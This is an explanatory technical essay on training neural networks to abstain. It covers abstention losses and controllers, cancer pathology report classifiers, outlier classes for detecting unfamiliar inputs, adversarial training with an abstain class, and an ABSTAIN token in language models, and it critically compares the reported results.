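The first term is small when the two probabilities together are close to 1, and the second makes abstention costly. For one training sample, let $r$ be the probability on the labelled class after rescaling the real classes to add up to one. Setting the slope at $q=0$ to zero shows that abstaining lowers the loss only if

$$r < \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the network gains from abstaining on samples where it assigns the label a probability below 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this threshold rises to about 0.91.

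This form also weakens what the network learns from samples that it declines. Suppose the network assigns a sample a probability of 0.8 for abstention and 0.02 for each of ten real classes. Leaving the penalty aside, the original abstention loss still pushes up the score of the labelled class with a slope of 0.143, while the form above does so with a slope of only 0.0044. Ordinary cross-entropy without abstention would give a slope of 0.9. A network trained this way should be slower to memorize a bad label on a sample it has declined, but also slower to learn from a difficult sample with a correct label. What the network has learned before abstention begins therefore matters. In a companion paper on predicting numbers, *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems* (2021), the same two researchers first train the network for a set number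 of epochs with an ordinary loss and only then switch to the abstention loss.

### Steering the penalty

After the switch, the program measures how many samples the network declines. If the share is too high, it raises $\alpha$, and if the share is too low, it lowers $\alpha$. Thulasidasan's thesis had already used such a controller, and a car's cruise control works on the same principle. Let $e_n$ be the measured abstention rate at step $n$ minus the target. The textbook form of the controller is

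$$\alpha_n = \alpha_{n-1} + K_P(e_n - e_{n-1}) + K_I e_n + K_D(e_n - 2e_{n-1} + e_{n-2})$$

where the three constants $K$ set the strength of each response. Suppose the target is 20% and the last two measurements were 30% and 26%. The term with $K_I$ raises $\alpha$ because the rate is still too high. The term with $K_P$ lowers it somewhat because the rate is already falling, which helps to avoid overshooting. The term with $K_D$ reacts to whether the fall is speeding up or slowing down.

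Thulasidasan measured the abstention rate on one batch of training data at a time and tried only low targets, such as 10%. This doesn't work well for high targets. With 32 samples in a batch and a target of 90%, the network makes only about three predictions per batch, so the measured rate fluctuates by chance. Barnes and Barnes solve this in their regression paper by measuring the rate over six consecutive batches, or 192 samples, which gives about 19 predictions at the same target.

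The controller also keeps abstention from disappearing in long training, because it lowers $\alpha$ whenever the abstention rate falls below the target. But it only tracks how often the network abstains, not whether it abstains on the right samples. A network that has memorized the bad labels could meet the target by abstaining on other samples.

### Ten classes, some with bad labels

The user has to choose the target, often without knowing how many samples are bad, meaning that nobody can predict their labels. Suppose that every sample in two of ten equally common classes has a random label. A fifth of the samples are then bad. As in the monkey experiment, a network can avoid the bad labels by learning to recognize the classes that carry them.

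When the target differs from the true share of bad samples, we can calculate the best case by assuming that the network declines every bad sample before any good one.

| Target abstention rate | Bad samples among those answered | Good samples declined |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 37.5% |

If the target is too low, the controller raises $\alpha$ until the network answers samples whose labels it cannot predict. The network then makes avoidable errors and, during training, keeps learning from those bad labels. If the target is too high, the controller lowers $\alpha$ until the network declines good samples too. This mainly reduces coverage, because the network gives fewer correct answers and learns less from the good samples it declines. The remaining answers may become even more accurate, since the network will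 tend to drop the hardest good samples.

Now suppose instead that 5% of the labels are wrong at random, across all the classes. You cannot tell from a new sample whether its label is corrupted, so the error rate does not justify a 5% abstention target once the network is in use. Any samples it declines must be difficult for some other reason. Any benefit must come from training, if the network learns less from the corrupted labels. In *IDK*, Barnes lists this "data cleaner" use separately from finding predictable states and predictable classes.

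The first climate test in Barnes and Barnes's regression paper imitated El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world. The researchers used artificial maps of sea-surface temperature with 900 grid points and shuffled the labels of particular maps, so that only some states of the ocean gave a usable forecast. The state of the ocean has the same function here as the smudge in the photographs, but it is something a climate scientist would want to find.

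In the regression tests, the abstaining network did better than an ordinary network whose least confident predictions were discarded. For classification, Barnes and Barnes report that the NotWrong loss outperformed other existing losses in several climate tests. These results support abstaining during training more strongly than the smudge test did, where the abstention class hardly changed the risk-coverage curve. However, the regression tests used artificial data, and the researchers chose the kind and amount of noise.

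In a simple test in Barnes and Barnes's regression paper, a network reached nearly the right abstention rate without a controller. In the test data, 20% of the points lie along a line and the other 80% form a shapeless cloud. The network predicts a number together with an uncertainty, and it abstains when the uncertainty exceeds a cut-off. With $\alpha$ held at 0.1, it answered 19% of the points, and its error was slightly below that of the best ordinary network. However, Barnes and Barnes picked 0.1 because it worked well, and they knew the correct rate, which a user with real data does not. They advise starting from a prior estimate of the share of difficult samples if one exists, and otherwise training networks at several targets and comparing them.

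### One abstention class for each question about a tumour

Staff at the US National Cancer Institute's SEER registries, which collect data on cancer patients, have to read every pathology report that a program abstains from classifying. In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) trained a network using a collection of about 320,000 reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. The network answers six questions about each report at once: the organ where the cancer began (site), the exact part of that organ (subsite), the type of tissue (histology), the side of the body (laterality), how the tumour behaves (for instance, whether it is invasive) and how abnormal its cells look (grade). There are 70 possible sites and 547 tissue types.

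The network turns each word into a list of 300 numbers and scans the text for patterns three, four and five words long. All six tasks share the layers that do this. Each task has its own output layer, with its own abstention class and $\alpha$, so the network can predict the organ in a report but abstain on the tissue type. Training averages the losses of the six tasks.

The registries wanted at least 95% accuracy on each task and at most 50% abstention, with a report counted as an abstention if the network abstained on any task. When both goals could not be met, the researchers prioritized keeping reports. The results below are for test reports from the same two registries.

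| Task | Ordinary network, all reports | Declined | Ordinary network, kept reports | Abstaining network, kept reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 91.98% | 24.46% | 98.75% | 98.80% |
| Subsite | 65.11% | 20.41% | 73.92% | 73.72% |
| Histology | 77.57% | 38.75% | 90.23% | 90.27% |
| Laterality | 91.34% | 43.94% | 98.36% | 98.45% |
| Behaviour | 97.91% | 0.00% | 97.91% | 97.85% |
| Grade | 76.71% | 24.09% | 83.21% | 83.35% |

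The network met the accuracy goal for site, laterality and behaviour, but not for the other three tasks. For site and laterality it exceeded the goal by a wide margin, which suggests that it abstained on more reports than necessary.

The last two columns show that an ordinary network of the same design was almost exactly as accurate as the abstaining network on the reports that the abstaining network kept. So the extra class helped to pick out difficult reports, as Dhaubhadel and colleagues conclude, but did not make the network better at classifying the rest. Barnes and Barnes found the opposite in their climate tests, where abstention during training improved what the network learned. The amount of data may explain some of the difference. The regression tests on climate maps deliberately used only 8,000 training samples, while the pathology network trained on far more reports, so bad ones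 may have affected it less. The table also leaves out the comparison that matters most for a user, which is with an ordinary network that declines the reports it is least confident about. A plain confidence threshold of this kind might have found an equally good set.

The reports that the network declines vary by task, so it keeps fewer reports when it must answer more tasks. It declined 24% of reports on site and 39% on histology, and 49% on at least one of the two. When it had to answer site, behaviour, histology and laterality, it kept 33% of the reports and got all four right in 90% of those. Adding grade reduced the share kept to 28% and the accuracy to 76%.

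Dhaubhadel and colleagues then ran the finished network, unchanged, on reports from Utah and New Jersey. It abstained more often on every task except behaviour, yet its accuracy on the reports it did classify was somewhat lower. For histology, abstention rose from 39% to 47% while accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.9%. A controller can hold the abstention rate steady during training, but afterwards the rate depends on the reports the network receives.

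### The price of 97 per cent

By 2025 the same group had 1.04 million reports and a stricter goal, because the SEER programme required more than 97% accuracy for use in practice. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* describes a version with five tasks, which do not include grade. Its training program targets only accuracy, adjusting each task's $\alpha$ to bring accuracy on the answered reports to 97.5%, plus or minus 0.5 points, with as little abstention as possible. Training ends when every task has met this target or exceeded it without abstaining. A narrower range can make training much longer.

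The table shows the abstention rates this required. Its last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the rate needed with a perfect ranking, which would lead to abstention only on reports that the ordinary network got wrong.

| Task | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with abstention | Declined | Declined with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 91.8% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |
| Subsite | 68.7% | 97.5% | 72.0% | 29.5% |
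| Histology | 78.6% | 97.5% | 78.5% | 19.3% |
| Laterality | 91.7% | 97.6% | 21.5% | 6.0% |
| Behaviour | 98.0% | 97.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| All five together | 52.2% | 97.5% | 87.3% | 46.4% |

For histology, the network declined about four times as many reports as a perfect ranking would have. Much of that gap is probably unavoidable. If the registry has recorded the wrong tissue type for a clear report, no network could identify that report as one to decline. At a target of 97.5%, even a small share of such labels accounts for most of the permitted errors, so the network has to decline many reports it would have got right in order to meet the target.

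Only about 13% of reports received all five answers, so a registry that needs complete records would have to send about seven in eight reports to its staff. The share with all five answers would have been even lower, about 4%, if abstentions on the five tasks had been independent.

The accuracy target is also an average over all answered reports, and accuracy differs greatly between types of cancer. The network meets the target mostly by answering the easy cases of common types. Among breast cancers, it declined 60% of reports of ductal carcinoma, the most common type, and correctly named nearly all the rest. For mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma, it declined 94% and never gave the right answer, so it must have answered the remaining 6% incorrectly. Outside the four most common breast types, it declined 98% of reports, and when it did name one of these rarer types, it was right about 5%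 of the time. A reader who assumes that each answer has a 97% chance of being correct will be badly misled about patients with unusual tumours.

Tuning $\alpha$ until the measured accuracy falls in a range gives a weaker guarantee than the certified threshold of Geifman and El-Yaniv, although the researchers speak of guaranteeing accuracy. It does not by itself give an upper bound on the error rate for future reports, with a stated chance of failure. All five tasks did end up inside the range, however.

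### Words that count towards abstention

Nobody had marked which reports were confusing, so Dhaubhadel and colleagues used LIME to learn why the network declined a report. LIME hides random sets of words in the report, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple model that gives each word a positive or negative weight. A positive weight for the abstention class means that the word pushes the network towards declining. The researchers needed about 100,000 altered copies of each report to get stable weights.

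For each of three cancers, breast, lung and prostate, they compared 320 reports that the network classified correctly with 320 for which it abstained from predicting the site. They counted eight words and word stems, chosen from LIME's most frequent results using a medical expert's view of what would separate the two groups. The results for the stem "metast", as in "metastasis" and "metastatic", were as follows:

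| Cancer | Correct reports with the stem | Declined reports with the stem | LIME found it important, among the declined reports with it | It pushed towards abstention, among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 47% | 53% | 90% | 71% |
| Lung | 40% | 65% | 85% | 31% |
| Prostate | 31% | 53% | 63% | 36% |

The breast reports are the best evidence for the method. The stem is nearly as common in correctly classified reports as in declined ones, so a keyword search would reveal little, but LIME separates the two groups clearly. In correct reports the stem counted against the chosen class whenever it had any effect, while in declined reports it usually counted in favour of abstention. The same was true of "primary", the pathologists' term for the place where a cancer began.

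For lung and prostate cancer, declined reports contain "metast" more often, but in about two thirds of the declined reports where LIME found it important, it pushed against abstention. The claim that metastasis makes the network abstain therefore holds for breast cancer but only partly for the other two. Dhaubhadel and colleagues also name lymph nodes as a reason for abstention in their summary, but their counts do not support this for the word "node", which pushed towards abstention in fewer than one in ten of the declined reports where it mattered. The researchers suggest that the particular nodes a surgeon examines may be a clue to the type of cancer.

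Missing information does not fully explain the abstentions either. The organ's name appeared in 64% of the declined breast reports, 46% of the declined lung reports and 75% of the declined prostate reports. It usually counted against abstention, as one would expect, but in a third of the declined lung reports where "lung" mattered, it counted in favour. The researchers read the cases in which an organ's name favoured abstention and found that the reports discussed several parts of the body.

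### Real ambiguity, or a habit of the registry?

A sample taken from the lung may contain breast cancer that has spread there. The registries record the organ where the cancer began, so the correct label for that report is "breast", even if the text is mostly about a lung. They also assign one label to each tumour, based on all the patient's records, and apply it to every report about that tumour, even those that don't contain the evidence for it. The word "metastasis" is therefore a sensible warning that the text and the label may disagree.

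Whether this is real ambiguity depends on which records the reader has. The origin may be impossible to determine from the report alone, in which case declining is correct, but the patient's full file may resolve the ambiguity. The word marks a real medical difficulty, but that difficulty causes errors because of how the registries define their labels. If they instead recorded the organ from which the surgeon took the sample, the word would give little reason to decline. Abstaining on these reports is acceptable for the registries' own work, since the staff who receive them can consult the other records. A hospital that used the network for a different purpose could get abstentions that make no sense.

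There is little evidence that the network responds to the difficulty and not merely to the word. LIME changes the text and measures the effect on the output, so it can show that the output depends on a word, but not that the dependence is justified. Dhaubhadel and colleagues admit that they could not tell without further work whether the method picks out the reports in which metastasis is irrelevant. They read reports by hand and found some with no information about the true label, some with conflicting information and some with incorrect information, but they did not count them because that would have required a great deal of expert labour. The similar accuracy in Utah and New Jersey makes it less likely that the network relies on quirks of two registries, but it could still rely on habits shared by all four, which belong to the same national programme. A direct test would be to give pathologists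 the declined reports without their labels and ask whether the text is enough to determine the label.

*Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* later examined tissue types instead of organs and replaced LIME with a faster method. The method multiplies each word's numerical representation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that representation. This takes one or two seconds per report instead of several minutes, so the study could cover about 13,000 reports. The researchers added up the weights of each word in each report and plotted the reports along the two directions in which these weights varied most. Reports that mention only one tissue type formed narrow rays. Those with words for two or more types lay beside the rays, and these conflicts were more varied and complex among the reports the classifier declined to classify.

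These plots explain abstention only indirectly. When the network declines to classify a report, the weights refer to the class with the second-highest score, which the network would have chosen if forced to answer. They show what counted for and against that class.

The individual cases are more informative, and several suggest problems with the labels. Lung reports often use "non-small cell carcinoma", an umbrella term that includes adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, but the network treats all three as unrelated classes. The registries' coding rules let them record the specific type if, for example, a physician has confirmed it clinically, but the pathology report may not mention this. The network declined to classify 99% of the reports labelled with the umbrella term. In another case, the network answered "ductal" for a breast report that described only ductal carcinoma, which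 looks reasonable from the text alone, but the registry had recorded a mixed type, possibly from another document.

Patterns in the data can also make the network answer when it perhaps should not. Some breast reports contained none of the words for a tissue type, yet the network answered "ductal carcinoma" and was right. The researchers attribute this to that type being so common that knowing the cancer was in the breast was enough. Such an answer may satisfy an accuracy target, but it contains no information about the patient's tissue, and it will be wrong for patients whose tumour is unusual. The researchers propose removing reports with wrong labels or too little information from the training data, having experts re-examine conflicting ones, and penalizing confusion between related types less heavily. They had not yet shown that any of these changes improves the network.

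## Unrelated images labelled "abstain": teaching a network to decline the unfamiliar

The pathology and smudge networks learned to decline kinds of input that were common in their training data, but out-of-distribution inputs are missing from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard method that looks for unusual values inside the network could barely tell the dogs from the familiar pictures. Training hadn't required a feature that separates dogs from cats, so the network hadn't learned one.

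An obvious remedy is to show the network unfamiliar pictures during training and label them "abstain". Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues tested this in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021), using 100,000 unsorted pictures from Tiny Images, a huge collection of small photographs from the web.

### One more class, and ordinary cross-entropy

The network has $K$ real classes and one abstention class, numbered $K+1$. Every unrelated picture gets the label $K+1$, and the network trains on everything with ordinary cross-entropy:

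$$L = E_{\text{familiar}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + E_{\text{unrelated}}\left[-\log p_{K+1}\right]$$

The researchers still call the result a deep abstaining classifier, but it shares only the extra output with the 2019 network. It has no abstention penalty and no schedule. In use, the classifier declines an input if $p_{K+1}$ reaches a threshold the user chooses.

What does the extra output learn? Take a group of training pictures that the network cannot tell apart, of which $n_{\text{in}}$ are familiar and $n_{\text{out}}$ come from the unrelated set. Cross-entropy on that group is lowest when

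$$p_{K+1} = \frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}$$

Suppose that the unrelated set hasn't been sorted, and 100 of its 100,000 pictures look just like one of the real classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, so the best abstention probability for that class is only about 2%. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, so the same 100 pictures raise it to 17%. Doubling the unrelated set, including the lookalikes, would raise it to 29%. A larger share of outliers therefore raises the abstention probability, but in this idealized case it doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so the user can compensate by moving the threshold.

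For a picture that resembles nothing in either set, both counts are zero and the formula gives no value. The network's output then depends on how it extrapolates. The method is supposed to handle such pictures, so only experiments can show whether it works.

### Outlier exposure spreads the probabilities instead

An older method also trains on unrelated pictures but adds no class. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced, the network learns to give every real class the same probability on an outlier. The second term of the loss becomes

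$$\lambda\, E_{\text{unrelated}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i\right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for pictures and 1.0 for text. The classifier then declines inputs whose highest class probability is low, as with the softmax response.

The two methods store the same information differently. Let $w$ be the weight of outliers among pictures of some kind, and $P_i$ the true probability of class $i$ among the familiar ones. With the extra class, the best outputs are $p_{K+1} = w$ and $p_i = (1-w)P_i$. With outlier exposure, they are

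$$p_i = (1-w)P_i + \frac{w}{K}$$

so ambiguity and unfamiliarity end up in one number. With ten classes, a familiar picture that could equally be a cat or a dog gets a highest probability of 0.5. A kind of picture that is a clear cat half the time and an outlier the other half gets 0.55. The extra class separates them, with abstention probabilities of 0 and 0.5.

Someone who only wants to avoid wrong answers may not mind the mixture, since both pictures are risky, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the input belongs to the task at all. Li and colleagues measured a similar confusion in ordinary ImageNet networks. They compared familiar pictures to which several labels apply with pictures from unknown classes, and uncertainty scores ranked the unknown picture as more uncertain in only about 60% of random pairs. With the extra class, however, a threshold on $p_{K+1}$ lets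 the cat-or-dog picture through, so the user needs a second threshold for ambiguity.

### How well the network detects what it has not seen

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested them on photographs of scenes (LSUN and Places365), objects from other classes (Tiny ImageNet), house numbers (SVHN) and random noise. The table gives their false-alarm rates for CIFAR-100. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar pictures that the network declines at the threshold where it declines 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The first two columns of figures are for the ResNet-34 network design and the last two are for a small Wide ResNet.

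| Unfamiliar pictures | Softmax threshold | Extra class | Outlier exposure | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 35.6% | 5.4% | 57.5% | 9.3% |
| Places365 | 55.2% | 29.6% | 49.8% | 23.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.3% | 10.2% | – | – |
| House numbers | 55.3% | 40.4% | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| Random noise | 33.7% | 0.9% | 12.1% | 13.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the softmax threshold had false-alarm rates between 19% and 53%, while the extra class stayed below 2% on all five test sets. The extra class also beat Monte Carlo dropout, rescaled probabilities and an ensemble of five networks, but none of those methods was trained on outliers, so the gain over them mainly shows that training on outliers is useful.

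Several other competing methods were designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Two of them, ODIN and a method based on Mahalanobis distance, run more slowly because they slightly alter each input before scoring it. Without tuning for each test set, the Mahalanobis method had a false-alarm rate of 43.4% on LSUN with CIFAR-100, against 7.1% for the extra class. The closest competitor was an ensemble that uses no outside pictures and instead trains each member to treat a random part of the ordinary training data as outliers. Its false-alarm rate on LSUN was 0.9% with CIFAR-10 and 16.5% with CIFAR-100, against 1.5% and 9.2% for the extra class.

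The comparison with outlier exposure is the most informative about the extra class itself, since both methods use outliers, but it isn't quite fair. The figures for outlier exposure come from the 2018 paper, where already trained networks were trained for ten more epochs with outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training with outliers from the start can work better. They also tried a reject class and found it less competitive than spreading the probabilities, though they give no figures. The two papers' findings therefore conflict on whether the extra class helps, and resolving this would take an experiment that trains both methods the same way.

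The results also vary a good deal between runs and networks. Over five runs, the false-alarm rate for house numbers had a standard deviation of 8 to 12 percentage points. For random noise, the small Wide ResNet averaged 13.3% with a standard deviation of 14.7, while a larger one averaged 0.7%. Such variation would be expected if training leaves the output for these inputs undetermined. The figures are lower or steadier for scenes and everyday objects, which are presumably common in Tiny Images.

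### A warning from the text experiments

For text, the unrelated set was WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The extra class had fewer false alarms than outlier exposure in 10 of 15 pairings. With a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the extra class had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% when the unfamiliar texts were other film reviews, from IMDB, compared with 32.6% for outlier exposure. When the unfamiliar texts were descriptions of pictures, the rates were 70.9% for the extra class and 33.0% for outlier exposure.

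The network rejected IMDB film reviews almost perfectly but failed on picture captions. It may have relied on a superficial feature, such as length or formatting, that captions share with the training reviews and IMDB reviews do not. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned about this. Unless they first processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the familiar texts, a network could identify the outliers from easy cues, and it became a weaker detector.

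There is also the question of whether rejecting the IMDB reviews is a success. They are positive or negative like any others, so a reader would probably want the classifier to answer. The benchmark counts every answer on them as a failure to detect. (The paper has a second table for film reviews, which compares the extra class with softmax thresholds and ensembles. Its figures repeat those for CIFAR-10 digit for digit, evidently by mistake, so they are no evidence about text.)

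### How many outliers, and how varied?

Thulasidasan and colleagues used 100,000 pictures throughout and did not test other set sizes or degrees of variety. The best evidence on the effects of size and variety comes from outlier exposure. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 pictures from Tiny Images worked almost as well as the much larger number they normally used.

The variety of outlier classes mattered more. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better). The scores were 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3%, and further classes added almost nothing. A CIFAR-100 classifier trained with CIFAR-10 outliers hardly improved on the plain softmax threshold.

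Artificial outliers worked less well than real ones. When the researchers added noise to familiar pictures and used the results as outliers, the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. Much as with the smudge in the earlier experiments, the network learned to recognize a marker, which didn't help it detect other unfamiliar pictures. Pictures from a generative network trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary also helped little. On CIFAR-10, the average false-alarm rate was 32.3% for the plain threshold, 37.3% with generated outliers and 11.8% after further training on real ones.

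Outliers that resemble the familiar data are not always the best ones to train on. Giving extra weight to the hardest outliers improved detection of the hardest test cases but made the network slightly worse at detecting noise.

### Can anyone label the unfamiliar?

Schuster raises two practical objections to training data labelled "abstain". Labelling by hand takes a long time, and people often cannot tell which inputs to label, because inputs that are hard for a machine may be easy for a human expert, and vice versa.

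The first objection does not apply to Tiny Images, because each of the 100,000 pictures got its label from the collection it came from, so nobody had to look at them. The second mostly does not apply to outliers, since a picture of a skyscraper belongs under "abstain" in a dog-breed classifier whether or not it is hard for the network to classify. But the second objection does hold for ambiguous inputs. A person marking difficult dog photographs will choose those that are difficult for people, not necessarily for the network, and a collection of unrelated pictures does not fix this.

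Schuster also worries that once "abstain" is a label like any other, choosing it amounts to giving an answer rather than withholding one. The loss does treat class $K+1$ exactly like the others, so in practice the network learns what the collection of outliers looks like. This raises a harder problem, because no finite collection represents everything unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues trained a network on two classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to detect hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that an "anything else" class is the most natural fix for a classifier trained only on its own classes, but that it works only when the training outliers represent what will turn up later. Training outliers may not do so in driving,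 for example, where the unfamiliar object is different each time.

The demonstration is clear but extreme, because it used only two outlier classes. Hendrycks and colleagues still saw a large gain between 10 and 30 classes. Their results also show that a finite set of outliers can teach a network to decline kinds of outlier that the set does not contain. A classifier of house numbers trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting icons such as emojis, with false alarms falling from 11.4% to 0.3%, and letters from street signs, with false alarms falling from 6.4% to 0.1%.

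How far this extends seems to depend on how narrow the familiar data are. House numbers look rather alike, so a network can learn to recognize them and decline the rest. This is harder with natural photographs because they vary so much. When Li and colleagues applied outlier exposure to a CIFAR-10 classifier, using object photographs as the outliers, detection improved on most of their test sets but not on handwritten digits. The extra class also did poorly on house numbers when CIFAR-100 was the familiar set, although with CIFAR-10 its false-alarm rate was only about 2%. Measured transfer is therefore good for a narrow task and weaker for a broad one. These measurements also come from test sets that researchers happened to have, most of them photographs.

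Training on outliers can also lower accuracy on inputs that the classifier should answer. In the same 2025 experiment, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on pictures that showed the familiar classes in altered form. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ to keep that loss negligible. Li and colleagues did not run this test on the extra class, but the formula for $p_{K+1}$ gives reason to expect a similar problem. A dog in an unusual setting may look more like the outliers than like the training dogs. The IMDB reviews may be an example of this.

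An alternative to collecting outliers is to train a larger network on far more data, so that it learns more features that might distinguish an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues recommend training on many classes, but found that this doesn't eliminate the problem. They tested DINOv2, a large vision network trained on internet-scale data, by fitting a detector directly to familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which no real user could do in advance. Even that detector fell more than five points short of a perfect ranking on unfamiliar classes similar to those of ImageNet.

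### Letting an attack choose the examples

If people cannot tell which inputs are hard for a network, a program can search for them. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a network answers wrongly. Its method, CARL, starts from a training picture and searches for a change of at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel that makes the current network answer wrongly without abstaining. The network then trains on the altered picture, and the search repeats against the improved network.

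These pictures do not strictly have the label "abstain". The network may either name the right class or decline. With $p_a$ for the probability of abstention and $\tilde{x}$ for the altered version of a picture $x$, the main version of the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \lambda\log\left(p_y(\tilde{x}) + p_a(\tilde{x})\right)$$

plus a term that keeps the scores from changing too abruptly between similar pictures. The second part has the same form as the NotWrong loss from the climate experiments. The first part discourages abstention on unaltered pictures. If the network gives both versions the same outputs, abstaining lowers these two terms only when the rescaled probability of the labelled class is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. That threshold is one third at $\lambda = 1/2$, one half at $\lambda = 1$ and two thirds at $\lambda = 2$. On natural CIFAR-10 pictures, the trained networks declined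 3.7%, 30.0% and 41.3% at these settings.

At $\lambda = 1$, the classifier was right on about 68% of natural pictures, declined 30% and was wrong on 1.8%, which gives a selective risk of 1.8 / 70, or about 2.6%. Laidlaw and Feizi compared it with a separately trained robust network that declines any picture too close to a boundary between classes. That network declined almost the same share, 30.1%, but was wrong on 7.0% of all pictures, a selective risk of 10%.

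The comparison leaves out the softmax response, so it may be a weaker case for learned abstention than it looks. Geifman and El-Yaniv's ordinary CIFAR-10 network of 2017 gives a rough idea of how well the softmax response works on natural pictures. Its selective risk was 0.92% at 78.6% coverage. That risk is about a third of CARL's, and its coverage was higher. Much of the difference comes from the underlying networks. Training to resist attacks tends to reduce accuracy. The robust network was right on only 77.1% of pictures when it answered all of them, against 93.5% for the ordinary one. A fairer test of the abstention class would compare it with a softmax threshold on the robust network at 70% coverage.

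CARL is therefore a poor choice for someone who expects no attacks. It is meant to keep attackers from causing confident errors, and which method does this better is less clear than which does better on natural pictures. With CARL at $\lambda = 1$, at least one of six attacks could produce a wrong answer on 35.8% of the test pictures. The rate for the distance threshold was 29.2%, but it faced only one attack. With a different form of the loss, CARL's rate against all six attacks was 28.2%. That version was right on 64.4% of natural pictures and wrong on 1.3%.

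At $\lambda = 1$, CARL's network also declined every picture of pure noise, though it had seen no noise in training. Laidlaw and Feizi take this as a sign that the abstention class expresses a more general uncertainty. But at $\lambda = 1/2$ the network declined none of the noise pictures, and the distance threshold declined 94% of them without an abstention class. Noise is also about the easiest kind of unfamiliar input to decline, so this is only weak evidence that the network would decline an unfamiliar photo, such as one of a hamster.

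## An abstain token in language models: what the share of corrupted samples changes

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step is a classification in which the classes are the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Like an image classifier, the model has to choose a class even when it has no basis for the choice. This can produce fluent but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. In *All We Also Need Is ABSTAIN*, a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Kanber (2025) argues that this forced choice is the main cause of hallucinations and adds an ABSTAIN token to the vocabulary so that the model can abstain instead.

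The token has the same function as the abstention class in the image experiments, and the loss is again ordinary cross-entropy. But Kanber makes the examples labelled "abstain" by corrupting genuine inputs instead of collecting unrelated ones. A program can corrupt inputs from any data set without human labelling.

### Damaged passages and nonsense questions

For each training example, the program adds, with probability $p$, a copy with a corrupted input and the label ABSTAIN. At $p = 0.2$ there is one corrupted copy for every five original examples, so the copies make up about 17% of the enlarged set. The program can corrupt an input by shuffling its tokens, replacing some of them with random ones, or adding noise to the numbers that represent the tokens.

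Neither part of the method is entirely new. The 2025 survey *Know Your Limits*, by Wen, Yao and colleagues, describes earlier work that trained models to predict "unanswerable" when given an empty or randomly chosen document. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, had also trained a single token for this purpose a year before Kanber, although Kanber contrasts the single token with existing methods, describing these as all teaching whole phrases such as "I don't know".

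Kanber's main test used a distilled (compressed) version of BERT, a small language model by current standards, and SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages of text. The table gives the mean and spread over three runs with different random seeds. The last column is 100% minus the percentages of correct answers and abstentions. This assumes that accuracy is measured over all normal questions, as in Kanber's other experiment.

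| $p$ | Nonsense questions declined | Normal questions declined | Accuracy on normal questions | Normal questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% ± 0 | 0.3% ± 0.1 | 57.8% ± 1.4 | 41.9% |
| 0.05 | 55.5% ± 21.0 | 2.3% ± 0.3 | 56.0% ± 1.6 | 41.7% |
| 0.10 | 89.0% ± 7.8 | 3.2% ± 0.6 | 55.0% ± 1.0 | 41.8% |
| 0.20 | 94.5% ± 7.8 | 8.5% ± 1.1 | 55.2% ± 2.4 | 36.3% |

Raising the share of corrupted samples from 5% to 10% greatly increased abstention on nonsense questions. Raising it from 10% to 20% added 5.5 points, less than the spread between runs, while abstention on normal questions more than doubled. Kanber therefore calls 10% the potential "sweet spot", although the abstract gives the 95% reached at a share of 20% as the result at the optimal level.

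The last column shows a less encouraging result. When up to 10% of the samples were corrupted, the model answered about 42% of normal questions wrongly, the same as without the token. It had learned to decline nonsense, but it still guessed when a sensible question was too hard, and most people call those guesses hallucinations.

How useful the abstentions are also depends on how common nonsense questions are. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning affects false answers, scores refusals by precision (the share of refusals that fall on unanswerable questions) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses), using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. With equal numbers of normal and nonsense questions, Kanber's model would have a precision of about 97% at $p = 0.10$ and 92% at $p = 0.20$. If only one question in a hundred were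 nonsense, precision would fall to about 22% and 10% respectively, so most abstentions would be on normal questions.

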